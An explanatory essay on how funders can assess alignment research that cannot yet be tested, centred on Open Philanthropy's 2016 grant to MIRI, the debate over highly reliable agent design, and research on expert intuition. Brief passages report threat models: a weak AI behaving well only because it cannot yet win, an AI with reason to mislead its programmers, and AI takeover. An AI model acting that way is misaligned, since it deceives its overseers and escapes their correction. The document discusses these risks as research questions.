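# How to judge AI alignment research that cannot yet be tested: intuition, argument and evidence

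## What an untestable research bet is

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including systems more capable than people, to pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers study part of the problem by experimenting on existing models. Other parts depend on what future systems will be like, or on which concepts will help people understand them, and no present experiment can settle those questions. An untestable research bet is a commitment of money or time to a research programme whose key premises nobody can test by experiment at the time.

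In 2016, the US funder Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that hoped to make advanced AI safer through mathematics and computer science. The grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. But MIRI's staff could not fully explain why they had picked the problems they worked on. Nate Soares, the executive director at the time, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the choice was "very much a question of mathematical intuition", and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was really difficult to pass on. After a long effort to understand the case for the research, Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced of its value and gave $500,000 instead.

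Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. MIRI now combines research with public outreach about superintelligence (AI that out-thinks humanity as a whole), and it thinks the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time.

### The mathematics in question

The work under review belonged to agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research into what reasoning, goals and agency are, which its practitioners see as groundwork for alignment. A typical problem concerns uncertainty about mathematics itself. Classical probability theory handles uncertainty about facts well, such as how a coin will land, but handles uncertainty about logical consequences badly. Under the theory, a statement must have probability 1 if it follows from what a reasoner already accepts, and 0 if its negation follows, however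 long the proof would take to find, and no real reasoner can meet that standard. For example, someone who has not computed the billionth digit of π will sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, although the answer is already fixed.

MIRI's researchers wanted a rule for assigning such probabilities that would respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. They also wanted it to learn from observed patterns, like the even spread of π's digits. According to Soares, the simple methods for doing each were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to a more general method, logical induction.

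This work was meant to contribute to AI safety indirectly, not to provide a design for an AI system. Soares expected practical AI to rest on something other than formal logic. But any general AI will have to reason about questions it lacks the time to work out in full, and people with no theory of that kind of reasoning will struggle to understand such a system or vouch for its safety.

### Three obstacles to a test

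The most obvious obstacle to testing a research bet is that the system its premise describes may not exist. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for formal explanations of how neural networks behave, is motivated by the expectation that modern machine-learning methods would produce severe misalignment if developers scaled them up to large enough computers and datasets. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the group describes how ARC hopes to detect structure as it forms during a model's training, use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour, and then use the estimator to assess safety. Researchers can try steps like these on small networks now, but they cannot run a network at the scale where ARC expects severe misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

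Other groups can test more of their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, and can check its explanations against networks that run today. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and supports safety research, can also check much of its work against current systems. Both still have to infer how far their findings will apply to later systems, though that gap narrows as AI improves. The problem remains for the premises that matter most to Soares and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who, as Lawfare points out, worry about hypothetical systems rather than existing ones.

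Waiting helps less when nobody agrees what would count as success. In 2018, a year into a new and largely confidential programme, MIRI described its goal as "deconfusion", its word for making it possible to think about a topic without repeatedly talking nonsense. It gave the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a student today who has learned later concepts. MIRI thought alignment was still at the earlier stage, and wrote that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem".

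That makes progress very hard to confirm. Soares was excited about logical induction because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier, rather than because of any particular theorem or algorithm. A sceptic can accept every proof in the paper and still deny that alignment is any closer, and MIRI conceded that, for the time being, the case for such progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. People also disagree about the goal of the whole field. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, and from handling it without gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith admits that the resulting definition is "somewhat deviant", since it does not assume that the AI systems end up aligned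 in the usual sense. Two funders with different definitions could disagree about whether the same finished programme had worked.

The remaining obstacle is that researchers may not get a second try after this kind of failure. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that any theory of how to survive an AI able to kill everyone has to generalise from experiments on weaker systems in safer conditions, because the experiments themselves must not kill anyone. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win a fight with humanity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Yudkowsky compares relying on that evidence to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

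Yudkowsky's essay also describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inner workings of a neural network, and they had vacuum chambers, but tests on Earth could not faithfully reproduce those eleven months in flight.

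Carlsmith accepts part of this and narrows the rest. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) mostly ties the "first critical try" to the first point at which AI could take over the world if it chose to. People can still learn from every failure short of that. They sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. The real worry about alignment is then a separate claim, that such practice will not teach enough. Carlsmith also thinks people might prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it, though preventing a group of AIs from becoming able to do so together looks harder.

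Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI grant, expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error, according to a passage a reader quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky does not claim that researchers can learn nothing from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of what researchers learn will apply to stronger systems, and nobody yet knows how to measure that in advance.

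### The checks that alignment lacks

Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) includes two of these obstacles in a longer list. Shimi argues that alignment research lacks many of the checks that scientists and engineers rely on, often without noticing. A bridge designer knows roughly the heaviest load the bridge must carry, but nobody has a useful upper limit on how capable an AI might become. Chemists can get hold of the substance they are studying, and rocket engineers can test engines until they stop failing, which is largely how the Apollo programme reached the Moon. Researchers also tend to assume that the future will look like an average of what they see now, that they can study a thing apart from its surroundings, and that it will respond simply when they interfere with it. A very capable AI could violate these assumptions by bringing about states of the world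 that used to be improbable, exploiting a detail that the researchers' model left out, or finding another route when they block the first.

Each of these assumptions also fails in some other field. Archaeologists cannot rerun the past, though they have ruins to study, and a cancer may adapt when a drug blocks one of its signalling pathways. Shimi thinks alignment is unusual because the assumptions all fail at once and the failures make each other worse. For example, researchers could wait to study a dangerous system until it exists, but only if they could then experiment on it safely. If they may get no second try, they have to start work before they have anything to examine.

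Shimi recommends that researchers say which of these assumptions their work depends on and defend them, so that critics know what to attack. Researchers can do this without agreeing that any of the assumptions fails. Shimi's series of posts, *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, analyses particular alignment results in this way, examining how each is supposed to produce knowledge. The advice is sound even for someone who thinks the list is too pessimistic. Much of the case for pessimism assumes an AI that changes the world on a large scale before anyone can interrupt it. Someone who expects people to be able to stop and correct AI systems can still expect to iterate, and so to use much of ordinary engineering practice.

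### Believing a theory and working on it

A funder who cannot test a theory can still ask whether it is true and whether it deserves further work, which philosophers of science call its pursuit-worthiness. Funding work on a theory may still be reasonable when believing the theory would be a mistake. Suppose a funder gives a theory a 10% chance of being right, and developing it would cost $3 million. If the work would be worth more than $30 million should the theory prove right, its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

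That calculation makes the project look better than it is, because a correct theory does no good unless the researchers finish the work and the people who build AI use it. If each of those has an even chance, given that the theory is right, the overall probability falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the prize has to be worth forty times the cost, or $120 million. The funder must also compare the project with whatever else the money could buy. But a year's work may show that an idea is hopeless, which is worth something if other people were about to spend ten years on it. These figures are invented, but they show that neither doubting the theory nor thinking it might be true is enough to decide whether to fund the project.

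Open Philanthropy partly fit this pattern when it decided to fund MIRI in 2016. It doubted MIRI's research, but it also doubted its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work. If the research had more potential than it seemed to, funding it could be very valuable, particularly as traditional funders were unlikely to do so. But Open Philanthropy also made the grant partly because of MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem and the time senior staff had given to the review, so it is not a pure case of pursuit without belief.

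### Intuition and argument

When no experiment supplies a figure like 10%, it usually comes from a mixture of intuition and argument. An intuition here is a judgement that a direction is right or promising, made by someone who cannot fully state their reasons. An argument is a set of stated premises and the reasoning that leads from them to a conclusion. Other people can inspect an argument and say which premise they reject, but if all they are given is an intuition, they can only share it or decide how much to trust the person who has it. Researchers often speak of research taste, which the Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* entry defines as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

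Most real choices contain both. One of the papers under review in 2016 was about reflection, the problem of how a system can reason about reasoners like itself. Results going back to Kurt Gödel limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, and MIRI suspected that this limit pointed to a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning. One reviewer was sceptical, and expected that a system would not run into the problem if it reasoned with probabilities from the sort of evidence people use to judge their own reliability. Soares agreed with most of this, noting that humans more or less manage to trust themselves.

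So the disagreement lay elsewhere, and Soares suggested two likely sources. One was how hard it will be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and the other was how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. A critic can dispute these premises, but nobody in 2016 could measure either, so each side held its view partly by intuition. Soares offered much less argument for working on this particular gap in the theory rather than another, beyond the observation that scientists often make discoveries by tugging at a loose thread.

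MIRI later defended this way of working with the example of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. The example supports the claim that a good intuition can come long before anyone can formalise it. It is weaker support for a bet on agent foundations, because Faraday could test a hunch with magnets and coils and find out within the day that it was wrong.

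## Writing the case down as premises

A funder can start to separate intuition from argument by writing the researchers' case down as premises. The funder first writes the end result that the researchers hope to reach, then the theory of change, which is the chain of steps by which that result should make AI safer. Each step is worded so that someone could deny it. The funder then marks each premise as argued if the researchers can give reasons for it, evidenced if they can point to observations that bear on it, or intuited if they simply find it convincing. Finally, the funder asks the researchers which premise they would give up last, because people often defend premises that they could drop without changing their conclusion, and the funder would learn very little from refuting one of those.

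Open Philanthropy did much of this exercise for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of MIRI's agent foundations work that seeks complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making. Daniel Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published the outcome in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017).

### The case for HRAD in four lines

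Dewey understood the end result to be a full description of how an AI system could think and choose actions to achieve a goal, ignoring efficiency. Ideally, the researchers would also explain why no other description was satisfying. The closest existing description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, and it is not part of the world it reasons about. MIRI wanted a theory for agents that are part of the world, may meet copies of themselves, and cannot work out everything that follows from their beliefs.

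Dewey reconstructed the reasons for wanting such a description roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
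4. Developers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, starting with a description of that kind.

Dewey agreed with much of this, accepting that nobody will be able to intervene in certain systems after a certain point, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI thought. But "certain systems" is weaker than "many plausible systems", and "some plausible design mistakes" is weaker than "even minor mistakes". Two people can both say they accept a premise while holding quite different versions of it, and the difference is much easier to see when the premise is written down.

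The list also leaves out two premises that its fourth line depends on, so someone could accept the first three lines and still reject HRAD. The missing premises are that HRAD can produce a description that applies to the AI systems people actually build, and that no other research could do the same job. Dewey doubted both, and concluded that there was about a 10% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help.

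Most of the support for these premises is argument rather than evidence. MIRI's case for the second premise draws on the history of basic science, where people such as Alan Turing and Albert Einstein made progress by following a sense that something lacked an explanation. That history is some evidence, but it leaves out the people who followed the same sense and found nothing. On the premise that no other research would do, MIRI's leaders saw some chance that another approach would make HRAD unnecessary, but they did not know of one. How strongly this supports the premise depends on how well they searched.

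Dewey's four lines were a fallback. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed cases, by talking to MIRI, holding discussions among its staff and technical advisers, and drafting arguments. None seemed to Dewey to capture MIRI's views very well, and Dewey and other staff did not find them very understandable or persuasive. This could mean that MIRI's researchers knew something they could not put into words, or that there was not much more to know. The effort did not settle which was true, but it showed that another draft was unlikely to resolve the remaining disagreement.

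### Objections and replies

Dewey's most concrete objection concerned complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences seem desirable. Dewey had found no case where such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or design a system that avoided one. If the approach were likely to work on advanced AI, some early version should already work on current AI, especially if the two turn out to be similar. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but Dewey thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI had in mind.

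Soares, replying to Dewey, said that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching through trees of possible moves, so people who knew those ideas gained little from it. Soares preferred the examples of Turing, Claude Shannon (who founded information theory) and Thomas Bayes. Bayesian justifications are useful in modern machine learning. For example, penalising large weights in a model is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the weights are probably small, which helps to explain why the penalty works and when it might not. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

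This answers a slightly different objection from Dewey's. Bayes's theorem is far from a complete description of an AI system, so its usefulness supports partial theories, which Dewey had not attacked. Soares seems to have noticed the mismatch and was unsure whether the two had misunderstood each other or disagreed about how much principled justifications help in practice.

A reader called Kaj suggested a more modest aim for HRAD, by analogy with software. Programs that run several processes on the same data often fail because the processes interfere with each other or wait for each other forever. Engineers developed temporal logics to specify precisely how such programs should behave, for example that any process requesting a resource will eventually get it. These logics make one difficult part of programming easier, even though they leave out the user interface and memory use. A funder could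 find this version of HRAD plausible while rejecting the version in Dewey's post, so it needs its own page.

Soares also reworded the third premise. In the new version, designers can make many intuitively small mistakes early on that leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. Soares compared these mistakes to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. A program that copies text without checking its length can therefore run past the space set aside for it, and this has been a major source of security flaws for decades.

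The C example is evidence that a small early choice can be very hard to undo, but the harm it caused was gradual, and programmers could work around it. The example therefore fits Soares's wording better than Dewey's. Soares did not expect a safe system to need perfect code, and thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. The next most likely result was a misalignment obvious enough that the developers would know not to deploy the system, though they might be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. So Soares's version of the argument needs a further premise to reach catastrophe, that some developer deploys the system anyway or fails to notice the flaw.

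The link between particular HRAD problems and particular dangers stayed vague. Dewey had taken the case to be about "unknown unknowns", problems nobody could foresee. Soares gave these less emphasis and said that MIRI often thought about failures that were easy to foresee, but his example was logical uncertainty, a problem chosen for its general usefulness. Dewey pointed out that this was not a foreseeable failure. MIRI's side then listed some, such as an AI system that has reason to mislead its programmers, or one whose objective matches the intended one only while the system is weak. It added that there is usually no simple relationship between an open problem and a failure, and that HRAD would help with many failures "in a gestalt way", so a funder marking the premises would have to mark this one as intuited.

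Dewey's last objection was that other research looked better, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. This approach drew heavily on Paul Christiano's work, and Dewey found the case for it much easier to understand than MIRI's. One reader thought that might be misleading, because far fewer people had criticised Christiano's ideas in public. A case gets longer and harder to follow as its proponents answer objections, so a young programme can look clearer than an old one just because it has faced less criticism. Christiano accepted the basic point, but replied that his approach was also easier to criticise usefully, since he was already writing code that people could examine. A funder comparing two written cases should check how much criticism each has received.

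### Four cases for the same research

Dewey reconstructed one case for HRAD, but MIRI's supporters had made several. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for HRAD into four kinds, drawing on published papers, online discussions and consultations with people who had stated positions.

| Case | What the research has to produce | Is it essential for alignment? | A main objection |
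|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge useful for AI safety | No | It could speed up AI development and leave less time for safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agency, with or without a precise theory | Yes | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may not help enough |
| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build an AI system from the ground up | Yes | No such theory exists, or it would not apply to practical systems |
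| Prediction | A theory good enough to predict roughly how any given AI system will act | Yes | The same, with a more demanding theory |

Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend but the least useful to a funder, because it gives no reason to prefer HRAD to other research. Wei Dai, for example, argued that studying decision theory helps people understand how an AI with flawed decision procedures might fail, but did not compare this benefit with those of other research. Dai also worried that such work might speed up AI more than it helped safety, and gave this as a reason for stopping.

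MIRI's staff made the deconfusion case more often than anyone else, and they often explained it by comparing alignment to rocketry. An account of MIRI's research on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compares alignment to steering a rocket to the right place on the Moon, which is a separate task from getting it off the ground. In 2018, Yudkowsky argued that trying to align AI without understanding minds and agency would be like trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or worked out how orbits behave.

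The analogy explains why MIRI's researchers would not say which part of an AI system their mathematics was for, since someone inventing calculus could not have said which part of a rocket it was for either. But it assumes there is something like calculus to find. The Moon landing depended on engine tests as well as Newton's laws. The two sides disagree about whether alignment is more like plotting the route or building the engine, and the analogy cannot settle it.

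The precise specification and prediction cases are both special cases of deconfusion, and people easily mistake one for the other. Rice and Manheim separate them with some elementary logic, developing a distinction that Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, had drawn. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how an advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system:

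∃x P(x)

Prediction requires a theory that makes it true for all of them:

∀x P(x)

The second claim implies the first, as long as at least one advanced AI system is possible, but the first does not imply the second. An engineer may fully understand one bridge design and still not know whether a bridge someone else designed will stand.

The stronger claim is much harder to establish. According to Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no procedure can always decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A theory of AI systems would therefore have to either make only rough predictions or cover only some kinds of system. John Wentworth, a researcher working towards the prediction goal, has in mind something like statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum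 mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

Understanding one kind of AI system is easier than learning to analyse whatever developers build, but it leaves more to do afterwards. Developers then have to build that kind of system, and it has to be good enough to compete with systems that nobody understands. Researchers who can analyse any system need much less cooperation from developers. A funder who writes "a theory of agency" as the end result, without saying which of the two it means, cannot write the remaining premises.

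### How precise the theory has to be

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction or indirection, and imprecise if it can support at most one. An abstraction leaves out detail to make a problem simpler. A programmer who adds two numbers does not think about the circuits that do the addition, and someone who designs a search engine barely thinks about individual additions. People can add level upon level because each one almost always works as those building on it expect. Indirection, a related idea, is the number of steps between a theory and its use. For example, one step leads from a theory of rationality to machine learning, and another from machine learning to a safe advanced AI.

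The definition comes from an objection by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on in this way, and that the AI systems in question were at least two levels above them. To illustrate how small errors add up, suppose each level works 90% of the time and the failures are independent. Something three levels up then works about 73% of the time, and something ten levels up about 35%. Engineers can do better when they know how often each part fails. For example, computers keep working when some of their transistors fail because the designers allowed for it.

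Demski proposed another way to reach high confidence, based on computer security. Security experts try to show that a system is secure using few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and they do not usually need an exact model of an attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions still have to be about the system somebody actually builds, and that an imprecise theory of rationality gives little reason to be confident in such assumptions.

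The definition is hard to apply to a new programme, because nobody knows how many levels a theory can support until people have tried to build on it. It is more useful for questioning the researchers. A funder can ask what they expect people to build directly on the theory, what they expect people to build on that, and how large an error each level could tolerate.

### Realism about rationality

This reflects a deeper dispute about whether a precise theory of good reasoning exists. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named it "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the page *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki. The page's title includes "something like" because people disagree about what exactly is in dispute.

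Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is central to biology, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since human reasoning and neural networks are both messy. This view was closely tied to Ngo's doubts about agent foundations.

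Demski replied that the comparison missed the point. Demski also thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, but wanted to study it anyway. Fitness belongs to the theory of evolution, and biologists who wanted to explain why animals resemble each other were right to look for such a theory. Shah answered that understanding fitness had not helped people build very much. People can use it to draw conclusions about closely related things, such as why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but nobody has used it as the bottom layer of something like a search engine.

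Shah then divided MIRI's apparent case into three claims: that researchers can learn more about ideal agents than they know now, that this knowledge will help people build AI systems they understand better, and that it will arrive in time to affect real ones. Shah agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but was so much more pessimistic about aligning AI without such knowledge that it seemed right to work on the assumption that it would come in time. Demski accepted that they really did disagree about how precise a theory of rationality could be. But the premise Demski would give up last was apparently that current approaches are very unlikely to work without a better understanding of reasoning, and most of the argument about momentum and fitness had not been about that.

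In 2025, Ngo reported a dramatic change of position in a comment on Alex Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025), and endorsed something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay had doubted. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) also gives a different theory of change, in which developers go on building neural networks without understanding intelligence, and researchers use an understanding of intelligence to align those networks. Ngo thinks that both MIRI and Christiano overlooked this possibility because they associated understanding intelligence with building an aligned AI from scratch. Under this theory of change, nobody has to persuade developers to adopt a new design, but the theory of intelligence has to apply to neural networks, which brings the argument closer to the prediction case.

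In the comments on *What just happened*, an earlier post in the same series, one reader raised the old objection again, that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a messy subject looks much like one that nobody understands yet. This is a good reason not to treat apparent messiness as decisive, but a weaker reason to expect a simple theory of intelligence, because the examples are all subjects where somebody found one. Ngo conceded that other fields had stayed messy.

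### How the written case misleads

A programme with several cases in its favour is hard to criticise, because its supporters can move between them. Rice and Manheim found that HRAD's proponents had sometimes used more than one case and sometimes left unclear which they were making. Suppose a critic argues that no precise theory of rationality exists. A supporter can answer that the aim was only deconfusion. If the critic then says that experiments on neural networks also reduce confusion, the supporter can reply that nobody will ever learn from experiments how to build an agent from the ground up. Both replies may be sincere, and they may come from different people, but together they protect the programme from criticism.

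The supporter's first reply also makes a later step in the argument harder to defend. It is easier to believe that HRAD will produce clearer thinking than that it will produce a precise theory, but harder to see how clearer thinking alone would make an AI system safe. Whenever researchers claim a weaker result, the funder should rewrite the steps that follow, because those steps must now explain how the weaker result would still lead to a safe system.

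Having several cases is quite legitimate if the researchers say so at the start. Rice and Manheim summarise the argument for giving HRAD priority as a logical formula, which with letters for its parts is:

S and not-M and (D or (F and U) or P)

Here S means that AI safety matters, and M that research on aligning machine-learning systems directly is promising. D means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. F means that researchers can find a precise theory, U that they can use it for alignment, and P that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. If F is refuted, D and P could still be true. But every route depends on S and not-M, so showing that the machine-learning research is promising defeats the argument for priority whichever case the supporters prefer. Dewey suspected that the disagreement with MIRI might be about how feasible the other research was, and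 Demski's exchange with Shah ended on much the same question. A funder would do well to start with that question. The formula also needs at least one more premise, that a theory would arrive in time, which Shah rejected outright.

Researchers may also write a case that none of them believed before a funder asked for it. Ngo doubts that MIRI chose its research by working out the consequences. In 2015, Soares described the guiding question as what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, and in his rocket essay Yudkowsky repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the research to its uses. Ngo also thinks that people can easily invent reasons why their work will have an impact, because the future could go in so many ways. A funder who insists on a complete chain of steps will usually get one, but the researchers who are best at producing it may not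 have the best judgement.

Demski gave a plainer reason for working on agent foundations: "there's still something I'm confused about". Demski added that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about agency, so curiosity was not the only motive. An early contributor to the field, credited for a result in a paper on cooperation between programs, commented on *What just happened* that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems people are developing now and is "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. A five-step theory of change would suit a funder's form better, but these answers are probably closer to how people choose such problems. If an important premise rests on intuition, the funder should leave it marked "intuited" and find out how good this researcher's intuitions have been.

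## Deciding how far to trust a researcher's intuition

Much of what a funder would have marked "intuited" in MIRI's case concerned its choice of problems, such as reflection. One reviewer in 2016 thought there were easier ways around that problem. For example, an agent could build a successor that builds another, up to some fixed number, with a new axiom of self-trust at each step. Soares replied that such fixes treat only the symptom, and attributed the choice of this problem to intuition.

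Soares called the judgements behind such choices "inchoate mathematical intuitions", and hoped outsiders would find them easier to assess once MIRI had a track record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it chose. Soares also thought the difficulty of assessing these intuitions explained much of the disagreement about how well MIRI was doing its work.

A funder should ask for a track record, but MIRI's would mostly show whether it could solve the problems it picked, not whether alignment required solving them. Soares thought MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that were not especially hard but did not suit the usual methods. Repeated success on these could mean that MIRI was excellent at choosing problems, or that nobody else had wanted to work on them.

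### Faraday and Archimedes

In 2018, MIRI compared its way of working with Faraday's and argued that individual scientists have often held "a mostly-correct body of intuitions for a long time" before anyone formalised them. MIRI thought Archimedes was an even more striking example than Faraday, because he did useful work in both integral and differential calculus long before a student could learn calculus.

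These examples give a funder a reason not to dismiss an intuition merely because nobody has formalised it, but they don't show how often such intuitions are right. Nobody has the real numbers, but suppose that 1,000 scientists each had a strong intuition they could not formalise, and 20 of them were right. Historians would write about the 20 and forget the rest. If only 30 had been wrong instead of 980, the history books would look much the same, but 40% of the intuitions would have been right instead of 2%.

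Faraday and Archimedes could both check their intuitions without waiting for anyone to formalise them. Archimedes worked out areas and volumes by imagining slices of a shape balanced on a lever, then proved the answers by a separate geometric method. But Maxwell's equations came about thirty years after Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, and calculus came about 1,900 years after Archimedes. Those delays are less encouraging for MIRI, which thought haste was essential.

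MIRI applied a looser test to its own intuitions. Part of its new programme grew out of work that the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun about three years earlier, when nobody there knew whether Fallenstein's intuitions would prove fruitful. By 2018, none of the staff expected the research to reach a dead end soon, because it kept leading to lines of inquiry they found exciting. Soares had also stumbled on a solution to an older MIRI problem while working on the new ideas. That solution was a real check on the intuitions, because MIRI had posed the problem beforehand. The staff's excitement was much weaker evidence, because it came from the same taste that was in question. MIRI's director later judged that the programme had largely failed.

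### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Psychologists have studied when professional intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often expert judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose judgement is remarkably good. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up information stored in the expert's memory. The expert may be unable to say what the cue was. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

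Such skill requires long practice with quick, clear feedback, in an environment regular enough to provide valid cues. A burning building probably shows some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. But a share price that is about to rise probably gives no public sign of it, because traders would already have acted on one.

Confidence does not make up for the lack of either condition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he could predict performance. Confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together rather than on how good it is. A researcher with a consistent picture of something nobody can test is therefore likely to feel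 very sure of it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A research leader can have a milder version of this problem. Until 2018, MIRI required new staff to match its research taste extremely closely, so agreement among its staff was weak evidence that the taste was good.

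### Lemmas, experiments and ten-year programmes

Professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. For example, auditors who are good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A funder should therefore assess a researcher's intuition separately for each kind of research choice.

A mathematician who chooses a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one, often learns within days or weeks whether it is true and whether it helps. This can happen thousands of times in a career, and mathematics is as regular as any subject. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions in which real expertise develops, and it includes mathematicians. Other people can give feedback too. When an outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma in one of MIRI's papers, a co-author posted clarifications that anyone could check.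 A funder therefore has good reason to trust an experienced mathematician about which lemma to try next.

Experiments on neural networks are noisier, but researchers still get plenty of feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI systems design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has already chosen the problem. Twenty-four experts worked on eight machine-learning tasks, with up to 40 hours on a single processor for each attempt. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. People learn this kind of habit by mistaking random variation for real improvement.

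The best AI system needed less than half as much computing time as the best experts to reach the same scores. But these tasks gave quick and clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two AI systems on four of the tasks, the systems' efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The tasks also did not test anyone's ability to choose a problem worth solving, which MIRI was asking funders to trust.

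Researchers get very little practice at choosing ten-year alignment programmes. They might make two or three such choices in a career, the results arrive years later, and people may disagree about whether the programme worked. The environment may also be too irregular for reliable intuition. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. MIRI's bet depended partly on mathematics, but also on which AI systems people would build and how soon, and predicting that is more like political forecasting.

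Skill at the smaller choices may partly carry over to the larger ones. Someone who has tried hundreds of lemmas may notice sooner than others that a whole approach is not working. But Kahneman thought that success at short-term tasks was one reason professionals became overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A funder can reasonably trust a mathematician's judgment about which lemma to try next much more than their judgment about which approach to spend the next decade on.

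### Knowledge that nobody can state

The strongest case for trusting researchers further comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell: most can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi thought that scientific discovery depended on this kind of knowledge, because scientists who could say exactly what they were looking for would already have found it, and scientists who had no idea could not look for it. Since scientists do make discoveries, he concluded that they must have some sense of an answer before they can describe it.

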